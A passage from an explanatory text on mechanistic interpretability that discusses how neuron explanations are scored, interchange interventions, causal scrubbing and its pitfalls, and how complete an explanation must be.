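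Later work confirms that many common scores are unreliable. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 of them by randomly removing half of a concept's correct labels or adding wrong ones. A good score should fall in both cases, but only five did so reliably. These were correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), the overlap score described earlier for logical formulas, and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed when the researchers calculated it only on top-activating and random examples, as Bills and colleagues had done.

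Checking only the inputs with the highest activations also failed, because it measures recall alone. For example, a neuron that is active on pets might be tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three pictures that activate it all show pets and all show animals, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. The overlap score gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5, because it also counts the three animals that leave the neuron inactive.

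Better tests need people to label many more inputs, but the cost has fallen. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way of choosing which images to show people. Together with other savings, it cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720. The method by Oikarinen and Weng mentioned earlier was the best, by a clear margin, of the five methods for explaining vision neurons in that study.

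None of these scores measures a neuron's effect on the output. Ablation does, but as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out, finding that a neuron is important doesn't show that its description is correct. A claim about function needs both kinds of test.

### Testing a neuron's part in an algorithm

The year test is an interchange intervention. The same method can test whether a neuron holds a variable in a proposed algorithm, as in the XOR network in the previous section. The usual score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

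Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes s = x₁ + x₂ and then adds x₃. A hidden neuron has the activation h = −(x₁ + x₂), and the output is x₃ − h. On the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), the neuron's activation is −9. Putting −9 into the first run gives 3 + 9 = 12, which is what the algorithm gives if s changes from 3 to 9. The neuron passes the test even though its activation falls as the sum rises, because its negative output weight cancels the sign. If the researcher had claimed that the neuron holds only x₁, the predicted output would have been 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the test would have refuted the claim.

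Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that the researcher still has to guess the right algorithm and the right neuron before running the test. Passing the test also doesn't rule out other algorithms, since two different ones passed on the XOR network.

Causal scrubbing tests the opposite prediction, that swapping certain activations should make no difference. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a researcher thinks a component detects even numbers. If so, replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on another should leave the output unchanged. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) applies this idea to a whole explanation at once, working backwards from the output. If a component is supposed to represent some property of the input, the method substitutes its activation from a random input with the same property. If a component is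 supposed not to matter, the substitute can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research tried this on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. They recovered 88% of the model's performance with an explanation of which heads matter and what one group of them reads. Adding a detailed account of another head lowered this to 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more substitutions and so has more chances to fail. The researchers also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer language model. These heads continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current word the last time it appeared. The simple version of the account recovered only 35%, but adding several more paths raised this to 86%.

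Scrubbing is more lenient than interchange interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes scrubbing as the most permissive of the formal tests and full causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, as the strictest. If an explanation includes a neuron that the model never uses, scrubbing that neuron changes nothing, so the test misses the mistake. An interchange intervention would expose it, because the output would not change when, according to the explanation, it should.

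Leaving out suppressors can make an explanation tested by causal scrubbing look more accurate than it is, just as it can raise a circuit's faithfulness. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers as an example. An explanation that omits such heads can recover the full performance even if it also misses some of the components that help.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows that a false explanation can get a perfect score for a similar reason. In one example, the correct answer is the sum of several numbers, the last of which is either −1 or 1. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. Suppose someone explains the model by claiming that the last number doesn't matter. Replacing that number at random makes the error 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest. The average is still 2, so this false explanation gets a perfect score.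 Looking at individual inputs reveals the problem, and would also reveal the two opposite effects of the "red" neuron.

### How complete an explanation has to be

Researchers disagree about how much of the network an explanation must cover. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a definition that accepts a causal account of "all or some part" of the change from input to output. Some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output. To meet that standard, the usual account of induction heads would also have to explain how the model recognises that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern, and how attending to an earlier "B" leads it to predict "B" again. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the stricter definition would exclude most early work in the field and that few researchers have adopted it.

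The scrubbing results are a good reason to demand more. The simple account of induction heads had seemed satisfactory, but it recovered only about a third of the performance. Opposite-sign neurons are another reason, because a path omitted from an explanation can reverse the sign of the total effect.

The main argument for partial accounts is that complete ones may be impossible. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that he doubted anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model. He now thinks researchers should judge their methods by how well they work on practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical test is weak evidence of how a method will perform in new situations unless researchers know why it succeeded.

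Practical tests can also be hard to pass. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

How much an explanation needs to cover depends on the claim. The researchers studying the "red" neuron could report an average effect of +0.78 without tracing any paths, because ablation measures the effect through all of them at once. To predict what the neuron will do on a kind of passage they haven't tested, they would need to know what activates it and which later components use its output.
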